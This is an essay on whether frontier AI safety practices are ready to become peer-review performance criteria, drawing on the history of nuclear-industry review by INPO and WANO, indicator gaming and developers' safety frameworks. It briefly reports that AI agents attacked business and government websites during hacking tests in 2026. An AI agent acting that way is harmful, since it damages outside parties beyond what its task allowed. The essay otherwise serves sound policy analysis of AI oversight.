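# Is frontier AI safety practice mature enough for peer-review performance criteria?

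## What is a performance criterion, and when is a practice ready to become one?

Frontier AI developers, the best known of which are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. During 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Several people have proposed that the developers submit to peer review, meaning evaluation by experienced practitioners from comparable organisations, not the refereeing of scientific papers. The idea comes from the US nuclear industry, where teams of peers visit each power plant and judge it against written performance objectives and criteria. To write such criteria, an industry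 has to know fairly well what good work looks like. It is not clear that AI developers know this yet, and criteria written too early could commit them to methods that later turn out to be poor.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that US nuclear operators founded in 1979 to evaluate one another's plants. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had partially melted down, and operators elsewhere concluded that bad performance by one company could destroy public confidence in all of them. INPO cannot license or fine operators; the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), does that and inspects plants separately. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which operators founded a decade later, reviews nearly every reactor in the world in the same way.

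### One evaluation, step by step

INPO does not publish its evaluation reports, but it has let the regulator watch its teams at work. Timothy Polich's *Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (1991) describes an evaluation he joined as an NRC engineer in September 1990.

The work starts well before the team reaches the plant. The team manager visits for a day to tour the site, meet the management and ask for documents. INPO's staff compile a report on the plant's history, with its operating statistics, the results of the last evaluation and what the utility did about them. Evaluators add data on component failures, the plant's procedures, completed work requests and the state of its self-assessments. They use all this to write a plan for each of eight areas, including operations, maintenance, chemistry and training. The plans differ from plant to plant and include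 another look at places where the last team found problems. The only item on every plan is whether the plant has acted on Significant Operating Experience Reports, which make recommendations based on serious events elsewhere. WANO issues such reports too, and its *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* states that WANO expects members to carry out the recommendations and sends its review teams to check.

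The Point Beach team had 22 evaluators and managers, some from INPO's own staff and others from the industry, and 18 of them stayed for the full two weeks. Most carried in their field notebooks the performance objectives and criteria for their area, which INPO had written and its member utilities had agreed to. Three kinds of lower-level document support these criteria. Guidelines give the detail, and INPO expects utilities to meet their intent. Good practices are optional examples of programmes that worked at one or more utilities. The "How To's" list what evaluators should look for in a given area, and INPO does not show them to the utilities.

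On site, evaluators mostly watch people work. They follow a job from start to finish if time allows and interview staff from mechanics to managers. They also divide up the plant and walk through all of it, noting each defect on an index card. The maintenance evaluators then pick 25 to 75 cards from one area and give copies to the plant's staff, who have a few days to say whether they already knew about each defect and when they expect to fix it. The answers show whether the plant's system for tracking defects works, which matters more than the defects themselves.

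Evaluators do not raise problems immediately unless they see imminent danger. Polich saw breaches of procedure and industrial safety that the team did not mention for a day or two, because it wanted to learn whether it had caught an isolated slip or a habit. He noted that NRC inspectors raise such breaches on the spot.

During the site visit, evaluators pool their observations at an evening meeting, pass them to their counterparts at the plant on the team's behalf, and leave behind a draft of every written observation. Nobody uses the word "finding" at this stage. At INPO's headquarters in Atlanta, qualified colleagues and the department manager then check each proposed finding for quality and consistency, drop some, add others and attach a recommended remedy. About two weeks after the site visit, a senior INPO executive and the team manager return to present the findings to the utility's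 senior managers, who can comment and correct errors. The utility then responds to each finding in writing, and INPO issues the final report once it accepts the responses. INPO also gives each plant a confidential overall grade from 1 (best) to 5, which Polich does not mention.

The chief executive is the most important reader of a peer review. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews Guideline* (2025), which covers plants about to start up, lists as one benefit of a review that the host's chief executive gets an independent and accurate picture of the plant's readiness. A visiting team has fewer reasons than a plant manager to make the plant look good to head office.

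After the final report on Point Beach, the utility was to send two letters on its progress, one six months later and one six weeks before the next evaluation. WANO's review cycle is longer. Taipower, Taiwan's state electricity company, recorded in 2011 that WANO reviewed each of its plants every six years. WANO's *Peer Review* describes a move to a four-year cycle, with a follow-up visit at two years, after the March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

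### Objective, criterion, indicator

A performance objective broadly states the result an organisation should achieve in one area of its work. WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) lists fifty. The "Equipment Failure Prevention" objective is, in effect, that a plant should use preventive maintenance and monitoring to prevent failures of equipment needed for safety, reliability or emergency response.

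A performance criterion sits under an objective and is specific enough to check. WANO's public factsheet omits its criteria, but the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) publishes a list that power plants in the state work under. One item requires that deferrals of scheduled preventive maintenance be infrequent and that designated managers justify and authorise them. A reviewer can pull the schedule, count the overdue jobs and ask who authorised the delays. This is a process criterion because the reviewer checks whether the plant follows a practice and does it well. Another item requires working, calibrated instruments. It is closer to an outcome criterion because the reviewer can check the state of the instruments without needing to examine how the plant maintains them.

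An indicator is a number that an organisation tracks over time. Nuclear plants, for example, count unplanned automatic scrams, which are rapid reactor shutdowns. Repeated scrams may mean that equipment is failing because people neglect maintenance, but they may also mean something else, and the count alone is not enough to identify the cause.

WANO tells plants that they can achieve excellence in an area without meeting every criterion under an objective. Polich recorded the same rule at INPO, along with another that a plant can meet all the criteria and still miss the objective. Criteria of this kind guide an experienced reviewer's judgement and do not add up to a score. AI safety practices can therefore be somewhat less mature when they become criteria, because a flawed criterion does less damage when a reviewer may overrule it. But the method then depends heavily on the reviewers.

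INPO bases its judgements less directly on indicators than on criteria. Its president, Zack Pate, explained why in a September 1989 letter, which Taylor (1989) submitted to the NRC's commissioners in *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*. Pate wrote that indicators can trail actual performance by months or even years, so INPO relies mainly on site visits. Evaluators also do not base findings on comparisons of indicators, because a finding has to identify the shortfall and an indicator may show only a symptom.

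Pate worried more about pressure on operators, who might hesitate over a scram that the reactor needed if they knew the regulator was counting. Of 61 recent NRC assessment reports, 37 mentioned scrams, and where a plant seemed to have many, the NRC typically said or implied that it should have fewer. Pate pointed to several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to shut a reactor down by hand, though he conceded that he could not attribute the delays directly to the NRC. James Taylor, the NRC's acting executive director for operations, mostly rejected the complaint. He did not think the examples showed widespread misuse, but he proposed to issue clearer guidance. INPO and the NRC kept separate sets of indicators, and *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), by the industry's trade association, NEI, still gives each set its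 own appendix.

Pate described a plausible mechanism but had no proof of harm. The same mechanism applies to AI. If a review body ranked developers higher for halting fewer training runs on safety grounds, engineers would have a reason to let a run continue when they doubted its safety.

Performance objectives generally transfer well between industries. WANO's objective on operating experience is for an organisation to share lessons from its own and others' events and use them to prevent more. An AI company could adopt it by replacing "station" with "developer". The objectives on independent oversight and safety culture would also transfer, though those on reactor chemistry would not. A company can accept all the transferable objectives without changing anything it does, so the question of maturity arises when someone has to write the criteria, which specify what a reviewer should expect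 to see.

### The proposals for AI

David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at the University of California San Diego, argued for an AI counterpart to INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board but is not an employee, so he has inside knowledge of the institution and perhaps some attachment to it. He credits INPO with separating two jobs that people lump together as regulation. One is to learn about new risks and help everyone avoid the worst of them. The other is to impose binding rules and punish violators. INPO does the first, and Victor thinks AI executives who call for regulation mostly mean the first.

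He does not discuss written criteria, but some of his conditions would shape them. The industry has to supply the experts, because review by people who do not know what they are looking for "can be worse than nothing". Reviewers would have to fit their work to the risk, so open-source models might need different treatment from closed ones, and the risk analysis "will need to be fluid as the technology changes". He doubts that AI companies will lend out key employees and risk their intellectual property, and suggests that a review body hire engineers who worry about keeping AI under control and pay them well. That would differ substantially from peer review among nuclear operators, where reviewers on loan from other plants have recently done the job themselves. A permanent reviewer's experience could be years out of date in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

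Victor would start with the large firms operating in the United States and expand from there. The week before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "embedded evaluators" who would work inside a developer and make sure it understands its risks. Victor sees a resemblance to INPO in these evaluators but thinks they lack the independence they need. He also doubts that any incident so far has been bad enough to bring about a serious system of self-regulation.

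In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Akhil Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI firms are hostages of one another. If one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel that they have to follow, and if one deploys a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, others may take it as permission. He regards government regulation as essential but asks whether the companies can act on their own before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He offers the nuclear industry, with INPO, as an example of one that managed to regulate itself. His argument explains why competitors might agree to inspect one another, but not what the inspectors should look for. An industry can have good reason to want peer review before it has any stable standard to review against.

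Some developers seem to share the motive. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's call, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Any such body would have to decide which practices are ready to write into standards while the risk analysis is still changing.

### Five tests of readiness

The uses that reviewers make of a criterion suggest what a practice must be like before it can become one. It should pass five tests:

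1. People in the field agree on what the practice is.
2. Independent reviewers who examine the same organisation reach the same finding.
3. Evidence, or failing that a sound causal argument, shows that the practice reduces harm.
4. The practice outlasts a review cycle.
5. The criterion separates strong performers from weak ones.

A practice needs **an agreed definition** before it can become a performance criterion, and AI auditing lacks one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law that sets standards for the organisations that would employ AI evaluators. That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to report in November on, among other things, whether to set standards for what counts as an adequate AI audit, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Until the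 state defines an adequate audit, it cannot require a company to meet that standard.

A practice can pass the test even if people carry it out differently. In its guidelines on performance improvement, which align with the May 2005 objectives and criteria, INPO expects members to carry out the intent and accepts that the means will vary. A practice passes if people who do it differently would still recognise one another's version and could say what would count as doing it badly.

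**Agreement between reviewers.** Nuclear review bodies use training and central checking to keep reviewers consistent. Taipower sent staff in August 2011 to a week-long course that WANO's Tokyo centre ran twice a year, because first-time reviewers may lack the technique and produce reports that satisfy neither WANO nor the plant. INPO checks every proposed finding in Atlanta. Neither practice measures agreement directly, as sending two teams to one plant and comparing their findings would. INPO's method would make that comparison hard. Polich saw no procedure to ensure that a team covered every objective, since INPO assumes that problems will become apparent and that trained people will connect them to the right objective. The NRC's maintenance inspectors worked from a fixed tree and had to evaluate every element at each utility. An AI review body that wanted to compare developers would need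 something closer to the NRC's tree, at least for the criteria it grades.

Raw agreement also flatters reviewers. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that two teams judge the same developer separately against 40 criteria:

| | Team B: met | Team B: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Team A: met | 24 | 5 |
| Team A: not met | 5 | 6 |

The teams agree on 30 criteria out of 40, which is 75%. But each team marked 29 criteria "met" and 11 "not met", and two teams that handed out marks at random in those proportions would often agree by luck. The expected agreement by chance is (29/40)² + (11/40)² = 0.526 + 0.076, or about 0.60. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, takes the agreement above chance as a share of the most that was possible:

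κ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The difference between the teams would matter to the developer mainly for its failures, because team B passed five of the 11 criteria that team A marked "not met". Kappa drops when most verdicts go the same way, so it needs careful interpretation. With the same 75% agreement and an even split between "met" and "not met", it would be 0.50. Forty criteria also give only a rough estimate, and the usual approximation puts the 95% interval for this example at about 0.04 to 0.71. A review body would therefore need many double reviews before it could tell which criteria its teams interpret the same way.

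Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind the state's new laws on auditors, pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Two teams that both depend on the developer's goodwill might agree because both were lenient.

**A reduction in harm.** The obvious evidence would be fewer accidents among developers that follow the practice, and for severe accidents that evidence will not arrive in time. Take another invented case. Five developers each operate for three years without a severe accident, which makes 15 developer-years. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per developer-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−15λ). The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

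λ = −ln(0.05) / 15 ≈ 3 / 15 = 0.2 a year

A record with no severe accidents is thus compatible with a rate of one every five developer-years, or one a year across the five companies. To lower the limit to 0.01 per developer-year, the same five would need about 60 years without a severe accident. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes a constant rate. Models keep growing more capable, and an accident-free year with a weak model is little evidence that a stronger one is safe. And if no developer has had a severe accident, the record provides no evidence that those who follow a practice do better than those who don't.

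Nuclear operators had more frequent events to count. Pate put the industry's unplanned automatic scrams at fewer than two per reactor for 1989, with well over a hundred reactors running, and the rate per reactor had fallen by a factor of 3.5 between 1980 and 1988. That is fewer than about 200 events a year, which is enough to learn from. An AI developer that logs its near misses may in time have a comparable series. Until then, most practices will have to rest on causal arguments, which will vary greatly in quality. People can accept without a trial that replacing a worn valve before it fails prevents some failures. An argument that depends on how a model would behave in circumstances no one has yet observed has more steps, and a sceptic can reasonably doubt several of them.

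**Durability.** Nuclear criteria change slowly, which is tolerable because reactors run for decades. Point Beach was still using INPO's April 1987 criteria in September 1990. WANO revised its own objectives and criteria in 2019, chiefly to make them easier to use (WANO, 2019). In the summer of 2018, seven years after the Fukushima accident, WANO was still working through its lessons, and Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reported that WANO would "soon" add an addendum on managing severe accidents.

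For a third illustration, suppose that AI safety practices have a half-life of 14 months, so that developers replace or abandon half of today's practices within that time. After a review cycle of 24 months the surviving share is

0.5^(24/14) ≈ 0.30

If practices have a half-life of 14 months, 12 of 40 criteria would still describe something developers do when reviewers return after 24 months. On WANO's four-year cycle, fewer than four would still apply. A yearly cycle would keep about 55% current but require many more visits. For 80% to remain current after 24 months, practices would need a half-life of a little over six years. The 14-month figure is an assumption, and practices don't become outdated at a uniform rate. Rules about who may copy a model's files will probably last longer than any particular test of what the model can do.

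The two-level structure of the nuclear documents makes it possible to write criteria down and still keep the risk analysis fluid, as Victor urges. An objective such as "the developer knows what its models can do before it releases them" could stand for many years while reviewers replaced the criteria beneath it every few months. Results from different reviews would be harder to compare, because a developer that did well in March and another that did well in November would have met different criteria.

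A performance criterion should separate strong developers from weak ones. Rollenhagen (2003) writes that the main objective of WANO peer reviews is to identify possible weaknesses so that plants can make their own improvements. A criterion that every developer meets, or that none meets, does little to identify weaknesses. WANO also needs to tell plants apart because it monitors each one between reviews and, according to its *Overview of Services*, uses the results alone to decide how closely to engage with it.

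Criteria most often fail this test by requiring only that a document exist, since a company can write a policy in a week. INPO's blue-card exercise is much better designed, because a plant that does not track its own defects can hardly create a tracking system in the few days it has to answer. Scram counts separate plants but fail in a different way, because a plant whose operators are slow to shut down may score better than one whose operators are properly cautious. With perhaps five developers to compare, any criterion will separate them only crudely, and the gap between second and third place may be just noise.

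### Settled, provisional, contested

How a practice does on the five tests determines what a review body can reasonably do with it. A settled practice passes all five, so reviewers can expect to see it, write a finding when they don't, and count it towards a grade or a comparison between companies.

A provisional practice has a recognisable core and a sound argument that it reduces harm, but nobody has yet shown that reviewers agree about it, that it will last, or that it distinguishes good developers from poor ones. A review body can write it down, preferably with an expiry date, and reviewers can use it to ask questions and suggest improvements. Grading developers on it would be premature, because the grade might depend on which team did the review or when.

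A practice is contested when informed people dispute what it consists of or whether it reduces harm. Reviewers can ask a developer what it does about a contested practice, why, and whether it has considered the alternatives. But marking the developer down for its choice would treat an open scientific dispute as settled.

These verdicts apply to single practices. One field, such as security, may well contain all three kinds, and a practice can move from one verdict to another as evidence comes in. In the meantime, a provisional practice can be a "good practice" in INPO's sense, which nobody is obliged to follow. The nuclear industry's performance indicators began in roughly this way. Utilities started work on them through INPO in 1980, and by 1983 most had chosen their own indicators, using an INPO good practice as the starting point. The industry agreed on a common set in 1985, five years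 after the work began, even though reactors hardly changed in that time.

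## How mature was nuclear operation when INPO wrote its first criteria?

Nuclear operators had less experience in 1979 than INPO's present standing might suggest. Shippingport, the first full-scale civilian power reactor in the United States, had started up in December 1957. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, about 70 power reactors were running, and US plants had accumulated very roughly 500 reactor-years. More than half of those reactor-years came after 1973 because the fleet grew so fast during the 1970s. Salem Unit 1, which INPO would evaluate in 1981 and 1982, had been in commercial service for 21 months when the accident happened.

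Five hundred reactor-years provide little evidence about the rate of severe accidents. If Three Mile Island counts as the only one, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one in about 20,000 reactor-years to one in about 90. Smaller events were far more common. In 1980–82 plants averaged 5.5 automatic scrams a year, or nearly 400 a year across some 70 reactors, and operators also had to report many lesser failures to the NRC.

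The industry had also wrongly concluded from its experience that complying with regulation was the same as being safe. William Lee, INPO's chairman, conceded this to the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting on 11 March 1980, transcribed in *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). After the accident, the industry set out to improve what Lee called the human factors: how people trained, followed procedures and managed the work. Operators had been doing these things for two decades but had not agreed on what good practice was.

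### Evaluations before criteria

INPO's planners did not claim to have such an account. The undated *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* describes plans developed under Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute. It proposes a division of about 40 people to develop "benchmarks". The division would collect existing practices from the plants, analyse event reports, compare methods abroad and commission studies of matters such as shift rotation, stress and alarm layout. Where possible, INPO would improve existing practices rather than replace them.

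INPO started visiting plants before this work was done. By the March 1980 meeting, it had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and had carried out one pilot evaluation. Another visit was to begin the following Monday. INPO's president, Eugene "Dennis" Wilkinson, told the commissioners that the first teams "won't be very qualified" and that they would develop the criteria and inspection method as they went. He planned to keep calling the visits pilots until the teams were good enough.

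The benchmarks came from the visits, past incidents, and the event reports that plants sent to the NRC. Wilkinson wanted each benchmark to describe the best performance INPO could find anywhere in the industry, not a minimum standard, and to keep changing as INPO learned more.

A benchmark of this kind can be set without decades of data if there are several plants that do the same job with varying success, and reviewers who can tell which do it well. INPO had plenty of plants and could borrow people who had operated them. But in 1980 it could not know whether the best practice at the time was good enough to prevent another accident.

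INPO planned to attach financial consequences to its inspections before it had settled their basic design. When Commissioner Victor Gilinsky asked what would happen to the results of an inspection, Wilkinson replied that INPO was still working that out. He expected to take them to the utility's top management and expected the written results to become part of the public record, though INPO later chose to keep them confidential. Lee added that the inspections would ultimately help decide whether a utility qualified for a new industry insurance scheme, which would pay for replacement power after an accident.

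### What INPO borrowed

Wilkinson had been the first captain of USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. Lee told the commissioners that Wilkinson had also helped design its prototype reactor, select its crew and develop its first operating procedures. Starr's advisory group included a former head of a naval nuclear power school and a veteran of Bettis, one of the laboratories that design naval reactors. By then the Navy had operated reactors at sea for 25 years, so it could supply people who had run reactors under strict discipline and inspected others doing it.

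Naval experience also supplied a way of organising inspectors. Wilkinson recalled that naval inspectors served tours of perhaps three years and were much better by their nineteenth visit. He therefore wanted each team to be mostly permanent staff, with one or two people on loan from utilities for a year or two, who would take home what they had learned. The standards themselves drew less directly on the Navy. A submarine crew works under a single command, while Wilkinson had to persuade dozens of separate companies, and he accepted that their training programmes could differ within a common framework.

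The inquiries into Three Mile Island had less to do with INPO's founding. Lee dated the industry's decision to April and May 1979, about half a year before the President's commission on the accident reported. Two members of that commission, Patrick Haggerty and Thomas Pigford, then joined INPO's advisory council. In December 1979 the President called for the industry to set safety standards and monitor compliance. Lee accepted the task but preferred "benchmarks of excellence" to standards. In May 1980 Haggerty, a former chairman of Texas Instruments, told utility chief executives that in their place he would also want an adequate quantitative measure of each utility's progress and would not be satisfied without one.

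### What changed between editions

According to *INPO status and evaluation program*, a monograph in the US energy department's database, INPO had evaluated 50 operating stations by December 1981, about 21 months after Wilkinson described his first pilot. In the same period its staff grew from 36 to 260 and its budget from $11 million to $32 million.

INPO revised its documents just as quickly. Its *Evaluation of Salem Generating Station* (1983), which reports on an October 1982 visit, carries over unresolved items from the 1981 evaluation and names the documents the earlier team used. One was already at revision 5, another at revision 2 and a third at revision 1. The utility's replies show that the earlier team had finished its work by September 1981. INPO had therefore revised one procedure five times within about 18 months of telling the NRC that it was still developing its criteria, though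 some of those revisions may have been minor.

More changes followed. A package of files from the NRC (2020) includes a 103-page copy of the "Performance Objectives & Criteria for Plant Evaluations", marked up with changes as of 17 August 1982. The list of areas changed too:

| Wilkinson's plan, March 1980 | Salem, October 1982 | Point Beach, September 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Management and organisation, including technical support | Two areas: organisation and administration; technical support | The same two areas |
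| Operating practices; operators' qualifications | Operations | Operations |
| Maintenance; condition of the plant | Maintenance | Maintenance |
| Training and qualification | Training and qualification | Training and qualification |
| Radiological controls | Radiological protection | Radiation protection |
| Emergency preparedness | Not a separate area | Not a separate area |
| Chemistry not listed | Chemistry | Chemistry |
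| Operating experience used as a source of benchmarks | One objective under technical support | Operating experience |

INPO added chemistry within its first few years and later made operating experience a separate area. Procedures and in-house audits, which Wilkinson had listed separately, became objectives within other areas. Emergency preparedness was no longer a heading in the plant evaluations, though INPO may have covered it in other reviews.

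The criteria also seem to have become less prescriptive. Each 1981 finding still open at Salem cites a lettered criterion in a numbered procedure. The 1982 report groups findings under broad performance objectives, and INPO explains that the team applied the criteria in light of its members' experience. By 1990, according to Polich, a plant could miss some criteria and still meet the objective. INPO seems to have moved gradually from checking items towards judging results, although changes in report layout are only indirect evidence of how the teams behaved.

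The objectives have lasted well. Salem's evaluators worked from at least 50, and WANO's 2023 list also has 50. One Salem objective, that preventive maintenance should contribute to the best performance and reliability of equipment, is close to what WANO asks of its members four decades later. INPO could state the aims correctly early on, but it needed more attempts to specify what a reviewer should look for.

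INPO sometimes identified a problem before it had worked out how to fix it. In 1981 it told Salem to extend its quality programme to equipment not directly related to safety. By the next visit the utility had done this only in selected cases, and INPO was still writing the good practice that would explain how. The utility proposed to wait for it. A criterion issued before its guidance can still identify a real weakness, but it leaves a company that is willing to comply unsure what to do.

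The early evaluations could also miss important problems. The 1982 team concluded that Salem was "being safely operated by qualified personnel". On 25 February 1983, less than a month after the date on INPO's report, operators shut down Unit 1 by hand. Investigators found that the reactor had failed to shut down automatically. The same failure had occurred three days earlier, but plant staff had not reviewed that shutdown carefully enough to notice. The NRC's October 1989 letter to INPO, the source for this account, describes the earlier event as the first of its kind at a US commercial pressurised-water reactor.

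INPO's team had seen some warning signs at Salem. Preventive maintenance consisted mainly of lubrication and legally required checks, and the plant had stopped sending failure reports to the industry's shared database. Neither finding changed the overall verdict. The later failure shows that a favourable verdict from an early peer review was weak assurance about a particular safety system. However, a two-week visit cannot test every component, and a single failure is little evidence about the method as a whole.

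Revision slowed later in the decade. The plant criteria Polich saw in use in September 1990 were more than three years old. By then INPO had also issued separate criteria for corporate headquarters (December 1987) and for training (March 1988). Teams had grown too, from the six to eight people Wilkinson expected to the 22 at Point Beach. An AI review body that followed the same course would spend its first two years rewriting its documents every few months.

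### The dispute over indicators

Haggerty's request for numbers may have been harder to meet than his fellow industrialists expected. A report of November 1984 contained 45 parameters, according to the history that INPO attached to its 1989 complaint, which Taylor passed to the NRC's commissioners. Only ten became the overall indicators that operators agreed on internationally in 1989. INPO stopped plotting industry-wide trends for the rest in 1988 because the totals were generally not meaningful. It also dropped several maintenance indicators because they did not reflect how well plants did maintenance.

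Definitions caused trouble even for something as concrete as a scram. In May 1984 an NRC official told an advisory committee that scrams had risen from an average of 5.5 per plant in 1980–82 to 6.5 in 1983. INPO, which had reported a fall, checked the figures and concluded that the NRC's 1983 figure included manual shutdowns and scrams during start-up tests, while the 1980–82 figure covered only automatic scrams.

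INPO had designed the indicators to help utility managers set their own goals and compare themselves with others. But in September 1984 an official at the regulator, the NRC, proposed tracking indicators instead of requiring a description of each plant's quality programme, partly to identify plants above and below the average. The commissioners approved eight indicators in 1986. Taylor's papers also record that a utility's chief executive told INPO that year that the NRC was cutting inspections at certain plants and would add more only if staff errors or scrams increased. The NRC (1988) expected its regular assessments of plants to provide a rationale for allocating its resources. An operator could reasonably infer that the NRC would send more inspectors if its plant's indicators worsened.

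Pate's fear that operators would hesitate over a necessary scram remained unproven, but he had a more concrete example from maintenance. An NRC regional office had pressed a plant to reduce its backlog of work orders. Staff became reluctant to file new ones, which made the backlog look better, and an INPO team then found that an exceptionally large share of the defects it saw were missing from the plant's system.

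The NRC replied that it knew of no unsafe action caused by its use of indicators. It thought the plant had reacted inappropriately in the backlog case, and that INPO should be teaching utilities not to manage the numbers. Yet when its own staff studied measures the industry was trying out under INPO's coordination, they found utilities manipulating indicators such as the backlog. The manipulation was worst where somebody had set goals and where plants could see how they compared with the rest of the industry.

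This finding undermines part of Pate's complaint, which blamed regulatory pressure. Regulators probably made things worse, but INPO itself asked utilities to set goals and wanted "healthy competition" between them. Pressure from peers alone can make a reported number unreliable. A review body for AI developers could keep all its data from regulators and still find that companies reported fewer near misses once it ranked them by near misses.

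The two sides agreed on some safeguards. The NRC left manual scrams out of its indicator programme so that operators would not hesitate to use them, but it continued to study them because one had led to the discovery at Salem. It also checked how easily its newest indicator could be manipulated before adopting it. In May 1991 its staff gave the commissioners a final policy statement on how economic incentives might affect safety, another subject on which INPO had asked for action. Scram counts remained in use, and a revised definition of a scram indicator was one of the main changes in NEI (2001), the guideline for the indicators that plants submit to the NRC.

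### Did the criteria work?

The fall in automatic scrams during the 1980s is consistent with INPO having made plants run better. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) also describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect on the fleet in 1998. The research found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even where the work was meant to improve safety.

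The result concerns reliability, not severe accidents, which were too rare to model from the US record. INPO's contribution is also hard to isolate, because every US utility with a nuclear plant belonged to it, leaving no American non-members for comparison, and over the same years the NRC tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Any estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how plants would have improved without INPO. The question for AI is whether the written criteria helped, and that is hard to separate from INPO's other work, which included training people, circulating lessons from accidents and putting pressure on chief executives.

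The modelling helps explain why utilities kept cooperating. INPO's executive vice president Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million. In 1988, INPO estimated that improvements in three of its indicators, including scrams, were saving the industry about $900 million a year. Much of what INPO asked for paid for itself. AI developers may find that some security practices do too, but a test that delays a model's release has no such obvious return.

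### Which starting conditions do AI developers share?

INPO's early history supports the case for writing AI criteria now. INPO sent out teams that it considered underqualified, wrote criteria from what they saw, and revised them repeatedly, producing a system that the industry still uses. It did this without proof that its criteria prevented meltdowns, and there is still no such proof. A sceptic can reply that INPO could start badly and still succeed because so much else was already in place.

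Stable technology was probably the most important of these advantages. When INPO returned to Salem in 1982, the reactor was the same as in 1981, so INPO could ask what the utility had done about each earlier finding. Frontier AI developers replace their leading models far more often than utilities replace reactors, so they have this stability only in slower-changing work such as access control.

The similarity of US plants also helped, though perhaps less than one would think. Most US reactors were large and water-cooled, but one of INPO's early evaluations was of Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, which used gas for cooling. Criteria about supervision, training or the control of work can apply to both. But this has limits today. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the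 others called it "too early" to commit fully to INPO's framework, partly because adapting it to smaller reactors raises questions. AI developers build broadly similar systems, so they partly meet this condition. But there are only a handful of them, compared with the 50 stations in INPO's first round, and with as few as five companies, a "best practice" may be something only one of them does.

Known physics gave reviewers something to measure against. INPO was able to tell that Salem's chemists were using methods that could not accurately measure iron, copper and chloride at the specified limits, because the limits existed and other methods could measure them. AI has no comparable theory for predicting what a new model will be able to do or how far a test might underestimate it, and this is the condition that AI developers most clearly lack. A reviewer can therefore check whether a developer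 ran its tests properly without knowing whether the tests were any good.

Everyone in the nuclear industry also knew they were trying to prevent damage to the reactor core and a release of radioactive material, so they could work backwards from that accident to lesser events and count those. In AI, almost everyone would agree that an agent should not attack an outside website during a test, but there is no settled view of which small failures are early steps toward a catastrophe.

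Finally, INPO could recruit from the Navy and from the utilities' own control rooms. Computer security has a similar pool of people who have defended valuable systems for decades. But nobody has spent 25 years operating frontier models, and the people who know them best mostly work for the companies that a review body would examine.

INPO's example is therefore a good argument for early criteria on how a developer trains its staff, controls access and follows up known problems, because a reviewer can judge these without a theory of how models behave. It is a much weaker argument for early criteria on whether a model is dangerous, because nuclear reviewers could judge how well people ran a reactor without first working out what the reactor was capable of.

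## Do developers' safety frameworks agree on enough to share criteria?

INPO had to collect existing practice plant by plant. A review body for AI could start by reading, because many developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities in a model trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that were public by that December. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted how many of them include each element:

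| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

The frameworks cover similar topics. All but one of the companies, for example, address the theft of model weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model. But METR counts a topic as covered even when a company writes very little about it. NVIDIA's entry for halting development is a remark that its approach includes "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". xAI's entry for halting deployment consists of two test scores, one of which is a dishonesty rate below 50% on an honesty benchmark. At OpenAI,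 an internal advisory group can find the safeguards insufficient, but the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. All three companies would say they have conditions for stopping, so a reviewer would learn little by asking only whether they do.

### From a menu to a legal duty

The headings probably match in part because the companies had a common list to work from. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published five days before the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, lists nine processes. The first, "responsible capability scaling", already contains most of METR's headings: thresholds, safeguards agreed in advance for each threshold, preparations to pause, internal accountability and outside verification. Officials presented the processes as options and warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. They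 were also describing what some companies already did, since leading developers had committed to six of the nine processes that July. So the similar headings in twelve companies' frameworks are weaker evidence of independent agreement than they appear.

The paper called for developers to define thresholds by observations so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. This amounts to the test of agreement between reviewers. The paper conceded that the science of evaluation was too new to provide observations that would reliably detect every risk.

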